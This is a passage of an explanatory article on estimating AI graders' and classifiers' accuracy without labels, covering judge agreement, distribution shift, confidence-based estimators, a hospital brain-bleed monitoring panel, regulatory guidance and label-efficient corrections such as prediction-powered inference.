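| All mistakes are independent | 0.904 | 0.829 | 0.740 |
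| 10% of answers fool all three graders | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 10% of answers are so clear that all three get them right | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

A fourth grader would help to rule out the first explanation. Suppose it is 60% accurate on ordinary answers and makes the same mistake on the refund answers. The auditor can then estimate grader 1's accuracy from three different trios, which give 0.904, 0.895 and 0.871. If the mistakes were independent, all three estimates would match. But the check needs plenty of data, because chance alone typically moves the last estimate by about two percentage points with one day's 5,000 answers.

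No number of graders would be enough to distinguish the second explanation from the third. In both, the panel is unanimous on an extra 10% of answers. The explanations differ only in whether the unanimous grade is right, so reversing the answer key on those answers turns one explanation into the other without changing any votes. A richer model of dependence between graders can describe this agreement very well, but whoever uses it still has to assume either that those answers are easy or that the graders are making the same mistakes. Grader 1's accuracy is 91% under the first assumption and 81% under the second.

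### Impossible answers as a warning

Corrada-Emmanuel instead looks for signs that the independence assumption has failed. If we assume that three judges make independent mistakes, their votes give a quadratic equation for the prevalence, whose solution contains a square root. When the errors are exactly independent in the sample, the square root must be a ratio of two whole numbers, because the prevalence is. If the number under the root is negative, no real prevalence fits the votes, so the auditor knows that the judges' errors weren't independent.

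The simpler formula for three graders can fail in a similar way. In the original example, without the refund answers, graders 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers. If grader 2 made every mistake that grader 1 makes, plus some of its own, they would agree on 90%. Grader 3 would still be independent of both, and its agreement rates would stay the same. The formula would then give grader 1 an accuracy of 101.6%, which is impossible.

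Corrada-Emmanuel tried the quadratic on a standard dataset for predicting income from census records, using 1,000 items, 400 of which had label a. One trio of classifiers, two of which had strongly correlated errors by his account, gave a negative number under the square root, which revealed the problem. Another trio gave a possible but badly wrong answer of 211 a's.

The root for the second trio wasn't an ordinary fraction either, which also proves that the errors weren't exactly independent. But this stricter test is too sensitive to be of much use, because even judges with no tendency to share mistakes will rarely have exactly uncorrelated errors in a finite sample. On an artificial dataset with nearly independent errors, Corrada-Emmanuel's estimate was 362 a's, fairly close to the true 400, yet the root still wasn't an ordinary fraction.

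The remaining practical warning is an impossible value, which tends to appear when some judges share more mistakes than others. If one pair shares unusually many mistakes, its agreement rate doesn't fit with the rates of the other two pairs. The warning is least likely to appear when all three judges share the same mistakes, as in the refund example, because the three rates rise together and the result looks normal.

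### Why the jury study was more encouraging

Rozza and colleagues found that weights inferred from agreement worked about as well as weights based on correct answers, whereas in Kohli's main test the Dawid–Skene algorithm did worse than a simple majority vote. These results conflict less than they seem to, because knowing the correct answers hardly improved the weights in either study. When Kohli used the answer key to weight his judges by accuracy, the panel reached 72.2% on MNLI, only 0.2 points above the majority vote.

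The studies differed in how much any set of weights could improve on a simple majority. Kohli's judges were about equally good, with accuracies between 64% and 72% on MNLI. The jury study's formula would give the best judge's vote only about a quarter more weight than the worst judge's, so weighting rarely changes the outcome. In the jury study, accuracies ranged from 24% to 75%. On a four-option question, the formula gives the strongest model's vote a weight of about 2.2 and the weakest model's a weight of about zero. A simple majority counts them equally, so even rough estimates of each model's reliability could help a lot.

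Rozza and colleagues also chose small models that differed in size, subject and family, so that they would fail in different areas. Their best model, for example, failed on arithmetic. The large general-purpose models on Kohli's panel had fewer complementary strengths.

The studies also measured success differently. Rozza and colleagues compared their jury with the same voting rule using better-informed weights, while Kohli compared his panel with nine judges that make independent mistakes. By Kohli's standard, the jury might not look much better than his panel. The jury's average confidence, calculated assuming independence, was 22 points above its accuracy, about the same gap as Kohli's on MNLI. Part of the jury's gap arises because it treated eight answers from one model as eight separate pieces of evidence.

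A firm whose graders vary widely in quality can reasonably use how often they agree with each other to weight them and to drop any that seem to be guessing. The weights will make little difference if the graders are all large models of similar quality.

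## How are deployed systems monitored when labels are missing or late?

A firm with only one grader has no agreement rates to use, but it may have results from a test before launch. Suppose that in March, people checked 1,000 of the grader's decisions and found that 80% were right. By June, the firm has many thousands of new decisions and no correct answers to check them against. It wants to know whether the grader is still right 80% of the time.

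A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was tested on and the data it receives in use. Without one, the March figure would still apply in June, apart from chance variation. So the firm has to find out whether the data has changed and, if so, how that affected accuracy.

### What a change in the data shows

The firm can easily see some changes by tracking how many questions concern each topic, how long the answers are and how many the grader flags. With 5,000 decisions a day, chance typically moves an 8% flag rate by only about 0.4 percentage points, so even a small change stands out.

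But a visible change doesn't necessarily affect the grader's accuracy. If the firm launches a new product, a fifth of the questions may suddenly be about it, and the grader may judge those answers as accurately as any others. If the flag rate doubles, the assistant may have got worse and the grader may be correctly flagging more bad answers.

Accuracy can also fall sharply without any visible change in the data. Suppose the firm cuts its refund period from 60 days to 30 on 1 June and forgets to update either model. Customers ask the same questions, the assistant gives the same answers, and the grader passes them as before. Every answer that promises 60 days is now wrong, but a program that compares May's data with June's would find nothing unusual.

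*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects questions from people who run such systems, including "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" Comparing inputs and outputs over time can show when it would be sensible to check some decisions, but it can't by itself establish that a model is stale.

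### Two answer keys for the same data

Suppose the grader uses a crude rule and flags every answer that quotes a price. In March, 400 of the 1,000 answers quoted a price, and half of those really were unacceptable. The other 600 answers were all fine. In June, 700 out of 1,000 answers quote a price, so the grader flags 700. At least two explanations fit:

| | March | June, if customers ask about prices more often | June, if the assistant has got worse |
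|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and unacceptable | 200 | 350 | 600 |
| Flagged but acceptable | 200 | 350 | 100 |
| Passed and acceptable | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 65% | 90% |

Under the first explanation, the assistant quotes prices more often than it did in March, but an answer that quotes a price is just as likely to be unacceptable. Statisticians call this covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the chance that a given input has a given label stays the same. Under the second, the assistant gives more unacceptable answers, but as in March, all of the unacceptable answers and a quarter of the acceptable ones quote a price. This is label shift, where the prevalence of each label changes but the mix of inputs within each label stays the same.

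The grader's accuracy has fallen by 15 points in one case and risen by 10 in the other, but the firm sees the same 700 flagged and 300 passed answers in both.

A standard way to estimate the new accuracy is importance weighting, which counts each mistake from the old test more or less heavily depending on how common such items have become. If $x_i$ is the input and $y_i$ the correct label for a decision the grader got wrong in March, its weight is

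$$w_i = \frac{p_{\text{June}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{March}}(x_i)} \quad\text{or}\quad w_i = \frac{p_{\text{June}}(y_i)}{p_{\text{March}}(y_i)}$$

The first formula assumes covariate shift, and the second assumes label shift. All 200 mistakes in March were acceptable answers that quoted a price. Answers with prices rose from 400 to 700, so the first formula gives each mistake a weight of 1.75 and predicts 350 mistakes in June. If the shift was in the labels, acceptable answers fell from 800 to 400, so the second formula gives each mistake a weight of 0.5 and predicts 100. Both calculations are correct given their assumptions, and the firm could not tell which one to use from unlabeled data, however much it had.

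*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves this in general. If the auditor assumes nothing about the classifier or the shift, the new accuracy is identifiable only when the old labeled data and the new inputs together determine how likely each label is for every new input. An auditor who knew those probabilities could build the best possible classifier and wouldn't need to estimate how good the existing one was. So no estimator can work for every kind of shift. An estimator that correctly returns 65% in the first version of June must also return 65% in the second, because it receives the same data.

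Outside knowledge can sometimes decide between the two explanations. The second is more plausible if the firm has just replaced the assistant with a cheaper model, and the first if a price rise has prompted customers to ask questions. Both could also be true. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that most research on estimating performance makes strong assumptions about where a change originates, commonly that the relation between inputs and correct labels stays the same. In practice, a new group of users can arrive just as a fault appears in the data.

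### Using a known prevalence

In the June example, knowing the prevalence would be enough to choose between the two explanations, because 35% of the answers are unacceptable in one and 60% in the other. In 2010, Donmez and colleagues proposed an estimator that uses a known prevalence to work out accuracy from unlabeled predictions.

The simplest case has two labels and a grader with the same accuracy $a$ on both. If a share $\pi$ of answers is acceptable, the grader passes the acceptable ones it gets right and the unacceptable ones it gets wrong, so its pass rate is $q = \pi a + (1-\pi)(1-a)$. Rearranging gives

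$$a = \frac{q + \pi - 1}{2\pi - 1}$$

If 80% of answers are acceptable and the grader passes 68%, its accuracy is 0.48 / 0.6 = 80%. This method needs only one grader, rather than the three used in the agreement method, because the share of acceptable answers is already known.

The result is sensitive to errors in the assumed prevalence. If only 75% of answers were acceptable, the same pass rate would imply an accuracy of 86%. If exactly half were acceptable, a grader equally accurate on both labels would pass half of the answers whether it was perfect or guessing, and the formula would divide by zero.

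The assumption that a grader is equally accurate on good and bad answers can also fail badly. Suppose 80% of answers are acceptable. A lenient grader that passes all of those and 60% of the bad ones has a pass rate of 92%. The formula gives it an accuracy of 120%, when it is right 88% of the time. An auditor would notice that 120% is impossible. But if the grader passed 85% of the good answers and half of the bad ones, the formula would give a believable 97%, when its true accuracy would be only 78%.

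Situations where someone knows the prevalence and still needs the estimate can be hard to find. A hospital may know roughly how common a disease is among its patients, but a firm worried that its assistant has got worse can't assume that the share of bad answers hasn't changed since last quarter.

### Trusting the system's own confidence

Most classifiers attach a probability to each decision, and the simplest estimate of their accuracy is the average of those probabilities. If a grader is 90% confident in one verdict and 70% in the next, its estimated accuracy on the two is 80%. This works if the grader is calibrated, meaning that it is right on 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence, and likewise at every other confidence level. Garg and colleagues note that models calibrated on one kind of data are seldom calibrated on another.

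They propose a method called average thresholded confidence, which doesn't take the confidence figures at face value:

1. On labeled data from before the shift, find the threshold that the right share of items exceeds. If the grader was right on 80% of March's answers, choose the threshold so that 80% of them lie above it.
2. On the new unlabeled data, count the share of items above the same threshold. If 72% are above it in June, the estimated accuracy is 72%.

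Suppose the grader is overconfident and gives every verdict a confidence between 94% and 99%. Its average confidence would suggest an accuracy of about 97%. The threshold method instead sets a threshold, perhaps 96%, that gives the correct 80% for March. It then relies on the share of items below the threshold rising and falling with the share of mistakes. Those items don't have to be the ones the grader gets wrong, as long as the two shares match.

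Garg and colleagues tested this on image and text classifiers with several kinds of shift, including artificially corrupted images, new versions of old datasets and groups absent from the training data. Their estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. They describe the carried-over threshold's success as an empirical finding and say that, by their own proof, it must fail for some shifts. The new refund period is one such case because the grader is still just as confident about answers that promise 60 days, so neither the average nor the threshold would show the change.

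### Comparing retrained copies

A developer can create a second judge by training the same system again. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks with the same design on the same data, changing only the training randomness. The two copies disagreed on about the same share of new items as either copy got wrong. Nakkiran and Bansal had earlier found this for copies trained on separate data.

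Two copies can be wrong together, so their disagreement rate need not equal their error rate. Jiang and colleagues use calibration again to explain why the two should match, this time calibration of the whole collection of possible copies. If the collection is calibrated, the correct answer behaves like the answer of one more copy. For example, suppose 80% of copies would answer A and 20% would answer B on each item in a group. Two random copies disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of these items. If A is correct for 80% of the items and B for the rest, a random copy is also wrong on 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of them.

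If A is correct for only half of those items, the copies still disagree 32% of the time but are wrong 50% of the time. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when someone monitoring a system most needs the estimate. They also point out that checking calibration on new data requires labels.

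A firm that buys its grader from another company can't retrain the model, so the method is of little use to it. The firm could ask the same model twice, but a model that learned the old refund policy will probably apply it both times. Retrained copies would make the same mistake, since they learned from the same data.

### A line through many models

Researchers who tested many models on old and new data noticed that a model's accuracy on one often predicts its accuracy on the other. If you plot each model's accuracy on the new data against its accuracy on the old data, the points lie close to a straight line. Finding that line requires labels for the new data. But *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when accuracies follow a line, the agreement rates between pairs of neural networks follow nearly the same line, and an auditor can measure agreement rates without labels.

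To use this, the auditor runs several models on both datasets. Suppose one pair agrees on 90% of the old items and 80% of the new ones, while another pair agrees on 80% and 65%. The line through these points is

$$\text{new} = 1.5 \times \text{old} - 55$$

in percentage points. A model that was right on 86% of the old items should then be right on about 74% of the new ones. With more than two pairs, the auditor can check whether the agreement rates really lie on a line, and should distrust the estimate if they don't.

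*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts the method to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adjust for particular tasks. But the original paper doesn't claim that the pattern is universal, and *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) notes that neither line holds under every kind of shift. In the refund example, if none of the models has information about the new policy, they agree as often in June as in May, and the method misleadingly shows no change in accuracy.

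### Recent tests

All of these estimators date from 2022 or earlier, and researchers mostly tested the later ones on image classifiers. Evidence from newer models suggests the basic weakness remains. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier findings that a data shift can damage a model's calibration even when the model keeps some of its accuracy, and that estimators that rely on confidence become less accurate when the data shifts naturally.

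*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) gives an extreme example of confidence scores becoming unreliable on new data. It uses a small classifier to decide whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question about it. On familiar data, the classifier's confidence differed from its accuracy by 10 to 14 percentage points on average. On an outside benchmark, the gap was 81 points. Choosing the classifier's threshold on the benchmark data instead of the original data raised accuracy from 14% to 87%.

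The classifier could still separate the two kinds of case fairly well, since a different cut-off worked well, but its scores no longer meant the same thing. The test measured decisions rather than accuracy estimates. However, thresholded confidence also applies a cut-off from old data to new data, so a change in what the scores mean would make its estimates unreliable in the same way.

Correcting the problem without labels didn't look promising either. One standard correction estimates the new prevalence from the share of items that the classifier marks positive, but that share depends on the threshold that had stopped working. Another, temperature scaling, makes all the confidence figures more or less extreme, but according to *Have I Seen Enough?* this can't change accuracy at a fixed threshold. A correction that used labels helped only when the prevalence had changed and made accuracy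 slightly worse when it hadn't, so deciding whether to apply it requires knowing the new prevalence.

Results for language models are less dramatic. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses agreement instead of correct answers to produce confidence scores for models that reason before answering. In one test, the calibration and test data were in different groups of languages. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 8 points with this method and 14 points with the probabilities the models assigned to their own words.

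An auditor who estimated accuracy from average confidence would be off by at most that gap, because errors in different directions partly cancel out. An error of up to 8 points may be acceptable for spotting a collapse in accuracy, but it is too large for noticing a fall from 80% to 75%. A second version of the method, trained on the word probabilities, did well on familiar data but worse than the raw probabilities when it was trained on one kind of mathematics problem and used on another. The paper suggests that the relation between these probabilities and agreement changes from one dataset to another.

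Since the assumption about the shift is what fails, an auditor can report a range instead. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) separates the part of a shift that an auditor can observe from the part that depends on unmeasured variables. The usual corrections deal only with the observable part. The paper's method calculates the worst performance possible for a given strength of the unmeasured influences.

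For the grader in June, an honest range would have to include at least 65% to 90%. Reporting that range would stop the firm from presenting either figure as a measurement, though it may seem unhelpful. The auditor still has to choose the strength of the unmeasured influences, and Lin and colleagues can infer it only when the new data are labeled.

### Five models that check a brain scanner's software

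Hospitals use AI products to detect brain bleeds on CT scans. These products are usually black boxes, so the hospital receives a verdict for each scan but can't inspect the model. The product also may not report how confident it is. These limits rule out methods that rely on confidence scores or retraining. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, built a panel of judges at Stanford University to monitor such a product.

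One monitoring method uses five neural networks of different designs, trained on 18,370 labeled scans from a public competition to detect bleeding. Each network examines the same scan as the deployed product and gives its own yes-or-no verdict. The share of the five that agree with the product, from 0% to 100%, indicates how far a radiologist should trust the product's verdict.

Fang and colleagues tested this on 2,919 scans from their own institution, 1,315 of which showed bleeding. The product was one that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared for sale. The table shows how often it was right and wrong. (The preprint doesn't say clearly whether its counts refer to the product's verdicts or to the truth, but only the first reading matches its totals.)

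| Product's verdict | All five agreed, product right | All five agreed, product wrong | At least one disagreed, product right | At least one disagreed, product wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | 632 | 21 | 151 | 39 |
| No bleeding | 847 | 117 | 697 | 415 |

The product was right on 80% of the scans but missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds, or 40%. It was wrong 9% of the time when all five networks agreed with it and 35% of the time when at least one disagreed.

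But for 117 of the missed bleeds, all five networks agreed with the product that the scan was clear. Fang and colleagues found that the mistakes with full agreement mostly involved very faint bleeding or features that closely resembled it. They also examined a smaller set of 281 scans in detail and found that, when bleeding was present, the volume of blood was the strongest influence on agreement. So the networks were most likely to agree with the product on obvious cases, and the faint bleeds that the product tended to miss were hard for the networks too. The product's maker hasn't disclosed its training data, so the product and the networks may also have learned from some of the same scans.

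### What the radiologist would see

Disagreement by one network isn't enough to trigger a warning. Fang and colleagues sorted the verdicts into three groups, with stricter conditions for warning about a "no bleeding" verdict:

| Product's verdict | More confidence | Same confidence | Less confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | all 5 agree | 3 or 4 agree | 0, 1 or 2 agree |
| No bleeding | all 5 agree | 1 to 4 agree | none agree |

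The radiologist gets a warning only when all five networks disagree with the product. If four networks detected bleeding and the product didn't, no warning would appear. This rule matters for the 415 bleeds that the product missed but at least one network detected.

The preprint reports the benefit as relative gains in accuracy, calculated as if radiologists corrected every mistake in the "less confidence" group. Those gains imply that the panel flagged roughly 100 of the product's 532 missed bleeds and 19 of its 60 false alarms, or about a fifth of its mistakes.

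The thresholds reflect a concern about unnecessary warnings. Bleeding was present in 45% of the test scans but only about 17% of scans in a recent count at the hospital, so Fang and colleagues recalculated the results for prevalences of 30%, 15% and 5%. They concluded that warnings about "bleeding" verdicts were worthwhile at all three prevalences, but they found a net benefit for "no bleeding" verdicts only at 30%. At 5%, these warnings raised accuracy by 0.4%, while 1.4% of the verdicts received an unnecessary warning.

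This comparison gives a needless second review the same weight as a missed bleed. At 5% prevalence, there would be between three and four needless reviews for each missed bleed found. Many hospitals would probably accept that, particularly since a flagged scan only goes through the radiologist's usual procedure.

A lower prevalence also makes full agreement look more reassuring. Of the test scans on which the product and all five networks reported no bleeding, 12% did have bleeding. At 5% prevalence that figure would fall to about 0.9%, but about 9% of patients with bleeding would still be missed by all six.

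### Where the radiology panel gets its labels

The panel runs without correct answers, but Fang and colleagues used many to build it. Besides the 18,370 labeled training scans, they needed labels to measure the product's accuracy at each level of agreement and to set the thresholds from those results. A hospital that adopts the panel has to assume that those accuracies apply to its own patients and scanners.

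In the policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) report that performance differed across gender, age and racial groups, probably because some groups were underrepresented in the training data or differed from the people in it.

Fang and colleagues suggest that hospitals could also track agreement over weeks or months, since a fall might show that the product has become less accurate. They didn't test this in the study. A fall would be ambiguous, like any other change in outputs. The product might have got worse, the five networks might be performing poorly on scans from a new scanner, or the hospital might be seeing more patients with faint bleeding.

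### When the answer comes later

Radiologists eventually write reports on most brain scans, but these reports are ordinary text and must be converted into labels before they can be used to score an AI product. Language models can now do this conversion, which makes it practical to score a product on far more scans than people could review by hand. *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (2025) used a language model to evaluate Aidoc's brain-bleed detector, and *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) describes a system of several language models for assessing a similar tool.

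As Fang and colleagues point out, this kind of monitoring is retrospective. It can show that a product missed too many bleeds last month, but it can't help a radiologist reading a scan now. The labels can also be unreliable. If the radiologist saw the product's verdict before writing the report, the verdict may have influenced the report and therefore the label used to score the product. The language model that reads the report is also a judge, and it can misread a sentence such as "no evidence of the bleeding seen previously".

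Labels that arrive late may also arrive in a misleading order. A lender learns within months that some borrowers have defaulted, but has to wait until the end of the loan to know that others have repaid it. If it scored its model after six months on only the loans with known outcomes, almost all of them would be defaults, and nearly every approval would count as a mistake even if the model was excellent. The lender can avoid this by scoring all the loans from one month together, after they have all had the same amount of time to default.

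Auditors can also use late labels to check estimators that work without labels. Each month, the auditor can record the accuracy an estimator predicts and compare it with the true accuracy once the labels arrive. If thresholded confidence has been within two percentage points for 18 months, including months when the inputs changed, the auditor has some reason to believe that the method's assumption suits this system. This record is only weak evidence of how well the method will handle a kind of change that hasn't happened yet, such as a recession for a lender that has operated only in good years.

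### Live conversations with no answer to wait for

Chatbot developers also want to know what happens in real conversations, which often never get a correct label. Anthropic's Clio tool uses language models to summarise and group conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and reports the patterns in aggregate. These patterns can show which kinds of request are common and how the mix changes over time.

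In a passage quoted by Rao and colleagues, Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic's tool Clio cannot "definitively determine user intentions behind a request". A locksmith and a burglar may use the same words to ask how to open a particular lock. The conversation therefore fits two correct labels, much as the 700 flagged answers in June fitted two answer keys. Having more language models read the same text wouldn't help, because the text doesn't contain the missing information.

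Tamkin and colleagues also caution that the patterns may not carry over to other AI systems and that chat data doesn't reveal the full effects of AI use on society. For example, someone may use a harmless-looking answer to do damage later. They describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. Reporting only aggregates protects users, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the models labeled individual conversations correctly.

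### What official guidance asks for

Rao and colleagues' report for NIST draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025, with more than 250 participants in total. It lists a lack of high-quality correct answers among the barriers to checking whether a system still works as intended. It quotes Dolin and colleagues, who write that labels after deployment are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" and call for methods that need fewer of them.

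The report surveys difficulties and offers no solution to this one. It also leaves open how to combine automated monitoring with human checks. Participants complained that there were no trusted standards for monitoring and that it was often unclear what to measure.

The US FDA has moved towards overseeing medical AI products throughout their life instead of only before approval. According to Fang and colleagues, its proposed approach includes continuous monitoring after a product enters use. Practice seems to be well behind this aim. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The paper argues that monitoring should use tests with stated error rates and as few labels as possible, instead of manual checks that hospitals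 carry out sporadically or after something has gone wrong.

In a 2026 policy brief, Fang and colleagues still find few guidelines on how to tell clinicians, as they work, how far to trust a prediction. They propose that policymakers consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring as a condition of deployment, perhaps overseen by a professional body such as the American College of Radiology. The brief promotes their own system, but a vendor could meet such a requirement in other ways.

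Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them once they are on the market. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. According to a Council of the EU document, one aim of the package was to make this monitoring more flexible by no longer prescribing a harmonised plan. The Council adopted the amending law on 29 June 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

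The tracker also reports that Article 72 has applied since 2 August 2026 to AI systems covered by certain EU product-safety laws. That date needs checking against the official text, because the amendments were also meant to tie the timing of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards. In a document published by IPEX, the information exchange for EU parliaments, the Commission listed guidelines on monitoring high-risk systems among those it was still preparing. A provider with no labels would need those guidelines to specify what counts as evidence that a system still works.

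## How much does a small set of correct answers buy?

If reviewers check 200 of the day's 5,000 grades, the firm can use the results to estimate the share of bad answers directly, or to learn what mistakes the grader makes and correct its other 4,800 grades. The second option usually saves fewer labels than you might expect.

### Correcting the judge's count

Suppose the grader flags 12% of answers as unacceptable, and the firm knows that it catches 80% of the bad answers and clears 95% of the good ones. If $\pi$ is the true share of bad answers, the flags are a mixture of bad answers caught and good answers flagged by mistake:

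$$0.12 = 0.80\,\pi + 0.05\,(1-\pi)$$

Solving this gives $\pi = 0.07/0.75$, or 9.3%. For a judge with flag rate $p$, sensitivity $s_1$ (the share of bad answers it catches) and specificity $s_0$ (the share of good answers it clears), the formula is

$$\hat\pi = \frac{p + s_0 - 1}{s_1 + s_0 - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. The denominator, known as Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose flags are unrelated to quality.

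The raw count of 12% is too high, even though the grader misses a fifth of the bad answers, because good answers are so much more common that false alarms outnumber misses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for the point where the error changes direction. For this grader, the raw count is too high when fewer than 20% of answers are bad and too low when more are.

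The corrected estimate is very sensitive to the grader's specificity. If the grader clears only 90% of good answers, the same 12% flag rate implies that 2.9% of answers are bad. If it clears 88%, false alarms could account for every flag, and the estimate is zero. At the original figures, a one-point error in specificity moves the estimate by about 1.2 points, while a one-point error in sensitivity moves it by 0.12 points.

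So the firm has to measure the error rates well, which takes labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. The study then corrected the counts for 65,704 pairs using error rates from 164 pairs with known labels. The model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. With three false alarms in 94 pairs, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. If the model called 5% of some group of pairs similar, the corrected share would be 2.2% at the measured error rates, but anywhere from zero to about 4.5% across that range. The study's confidence intervals allow for this uncertainty but assume that the error rates are the same for all 65,704 pairs.

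No correction can help when the judge flags nothing, because with $p = 0$ the formula gives zero or a negative number. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge monitoring AI agents that handled customers' transactions. The judge raised no flags in one batch, though human reviewers confirmed 23 defects there.

A firm that only needs to know whether quality meets a standard can convert the standard into a flag rate instead of correcting the flag count, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does. If at most 5% of answers may be bad, a grader with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 8.75% of answers at that limit. The firm then tests whether the real flag rate is convincingly below 8.75%, allowing for uncertainty in the grader's two error rates.

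### Reusing old error rates

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that a correction based on previously measured error rates still works when the share of bad answers changes, provided that the grader's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct. A new version of the assistant can easily break this condition, which is the label-shift assumption from the previous section, so the firm can't count on measuring the grader's error rates once and using them for years.

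Suppose 10% of the old assistant's answers are bad, compared with 12% of the new one's. The grader catches 80% of the old assistant's bad answers but only half of the new one's, because the new one's mistakes are subtler. It passes 95% of good answers from either assistant.

| | Truly bad | Flagged | Corrected with the old error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old assistant | 10% | 12.5% | 10% |
| New assistant | 12% | 10.4% | 7.2% |

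The firm would conclude that the new assistant is nearly three points better, when it is two points worse. Checking more of the old assistant's answers would only make the firm more confident in this mistake.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found such a reversal in real data, comparing the models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. On biology questions, the judge, Mistral Large, had a $J$ of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using the same error rates for both models in biology gave a confident but wrong ranking. The problem is worst for poor judges, because the correction divides any mismatch in the error rates by $J$.

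Fiedler recommends measuring $J$ separately for each model before sharing error rates between them. This measurement uses some of the labels that sharing was meant to save. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* offers a version of the correction that lets a judge's error rates vary between kinds of output.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids carrying over old error rates. The auditor takes the judge's average over all the items and adds the average correction from a random sample of the same items. If $\tilde s_i$ is the judge's grade for item $i$ (1 for acceptable, 0 for unacceptable) and $s_i$ is the correct grade, the estimate is

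$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j - \tilde s_j\right)$$

where the first sum covers the $N$ unchecked items and the second covers the $n$ checked ones.

Suppose the judge accepts 92% of a very large set of answers. Reviewers check 500 at random and find that it wrongly accepted 7% of them and wrongly rejected 3%. The average correction is −7 + 3 = −4 points, so the estimated share of correct answers is 88%. The correction works whatever the direction or cause of the judge's bias, because the random sample measures that bias directly.

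But the gain in precision is tiny. Each correction is −1, 0 or +1, and the variance of the corrections is 0.07 + 0.03 − 0.04² = 0.0984. Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.40 percentage points. If the firm used only the 500 checked answers, the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.88 \times 0.12/500}$, or 1.45 points. Adding the judge's thousands of verdicts therefore improves precision about as much as checking 37 more answers would.

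The auditor can do better by trusting the judge only partly. A refinement called PPI++ can be written as

$$\hat\theta = \bar s_{\text{checked}} + \lambda\left(\bar{\tilde s}_{\text{all}} - \bar{\tilde s}_{\text{checked}}\right)$$

This estimate starts from the share of acceptable answers in the checked sample. If the judge accepted 90% of the checked answers but 92% overall, the sample was probably slightly worse than average, so the estimate should be a little higher than that share. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much higher. Here the best $\lambda$ is about 0.55, which lowers the standard error to 1.29 points, as if reviewers had checked 633 answers instead of 500.

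The same arithmetic shows how the methods compare for the grader that flagged 12% of the day's 5,000 answers, if reviewers check 200 of them at random:

| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The 200 checked answers alone | 2.1 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 2.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference, $\lambda = 1$ | 1.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best $\lambda$ | 1.5 |

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than simply using the share of bad answers among the 200 checked ones. It uses the checked answers only to measure the grader's error rates, and ignores how many of them were bad. It makes more sense when the checked answers come from another period or another mix of questions, so that their share of bad answers doesn't apply to today's answers.

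### Why the judge can't replace most of the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that a judge no more capable than the system it evaluates can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. The result has several conditions:

- Each answer is either right or wrong, and so is each verdict.
- The auditor chooses the items to check at random.
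- The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero.
- The judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the system's answers are.

The number of unchecked items makes no difference, so a million extra verdicts don't raise the limit.

To see why, suppose the assistant and the judge are each right 90% of the time. In the best case for the auditor, the judge rejects every bad answer and wrongly rejects an equal number of good ones. Every answer it passes is then good, while the fifth of answers it rejects are half good and half bad. Using the judge's verdicts reduces the variance per answer from 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the auditor needs 0.05/0.09, or 56%, as many labels as without the judge. If the assistant and the judge were each right 99% of the time, the figure would be 50.5%.

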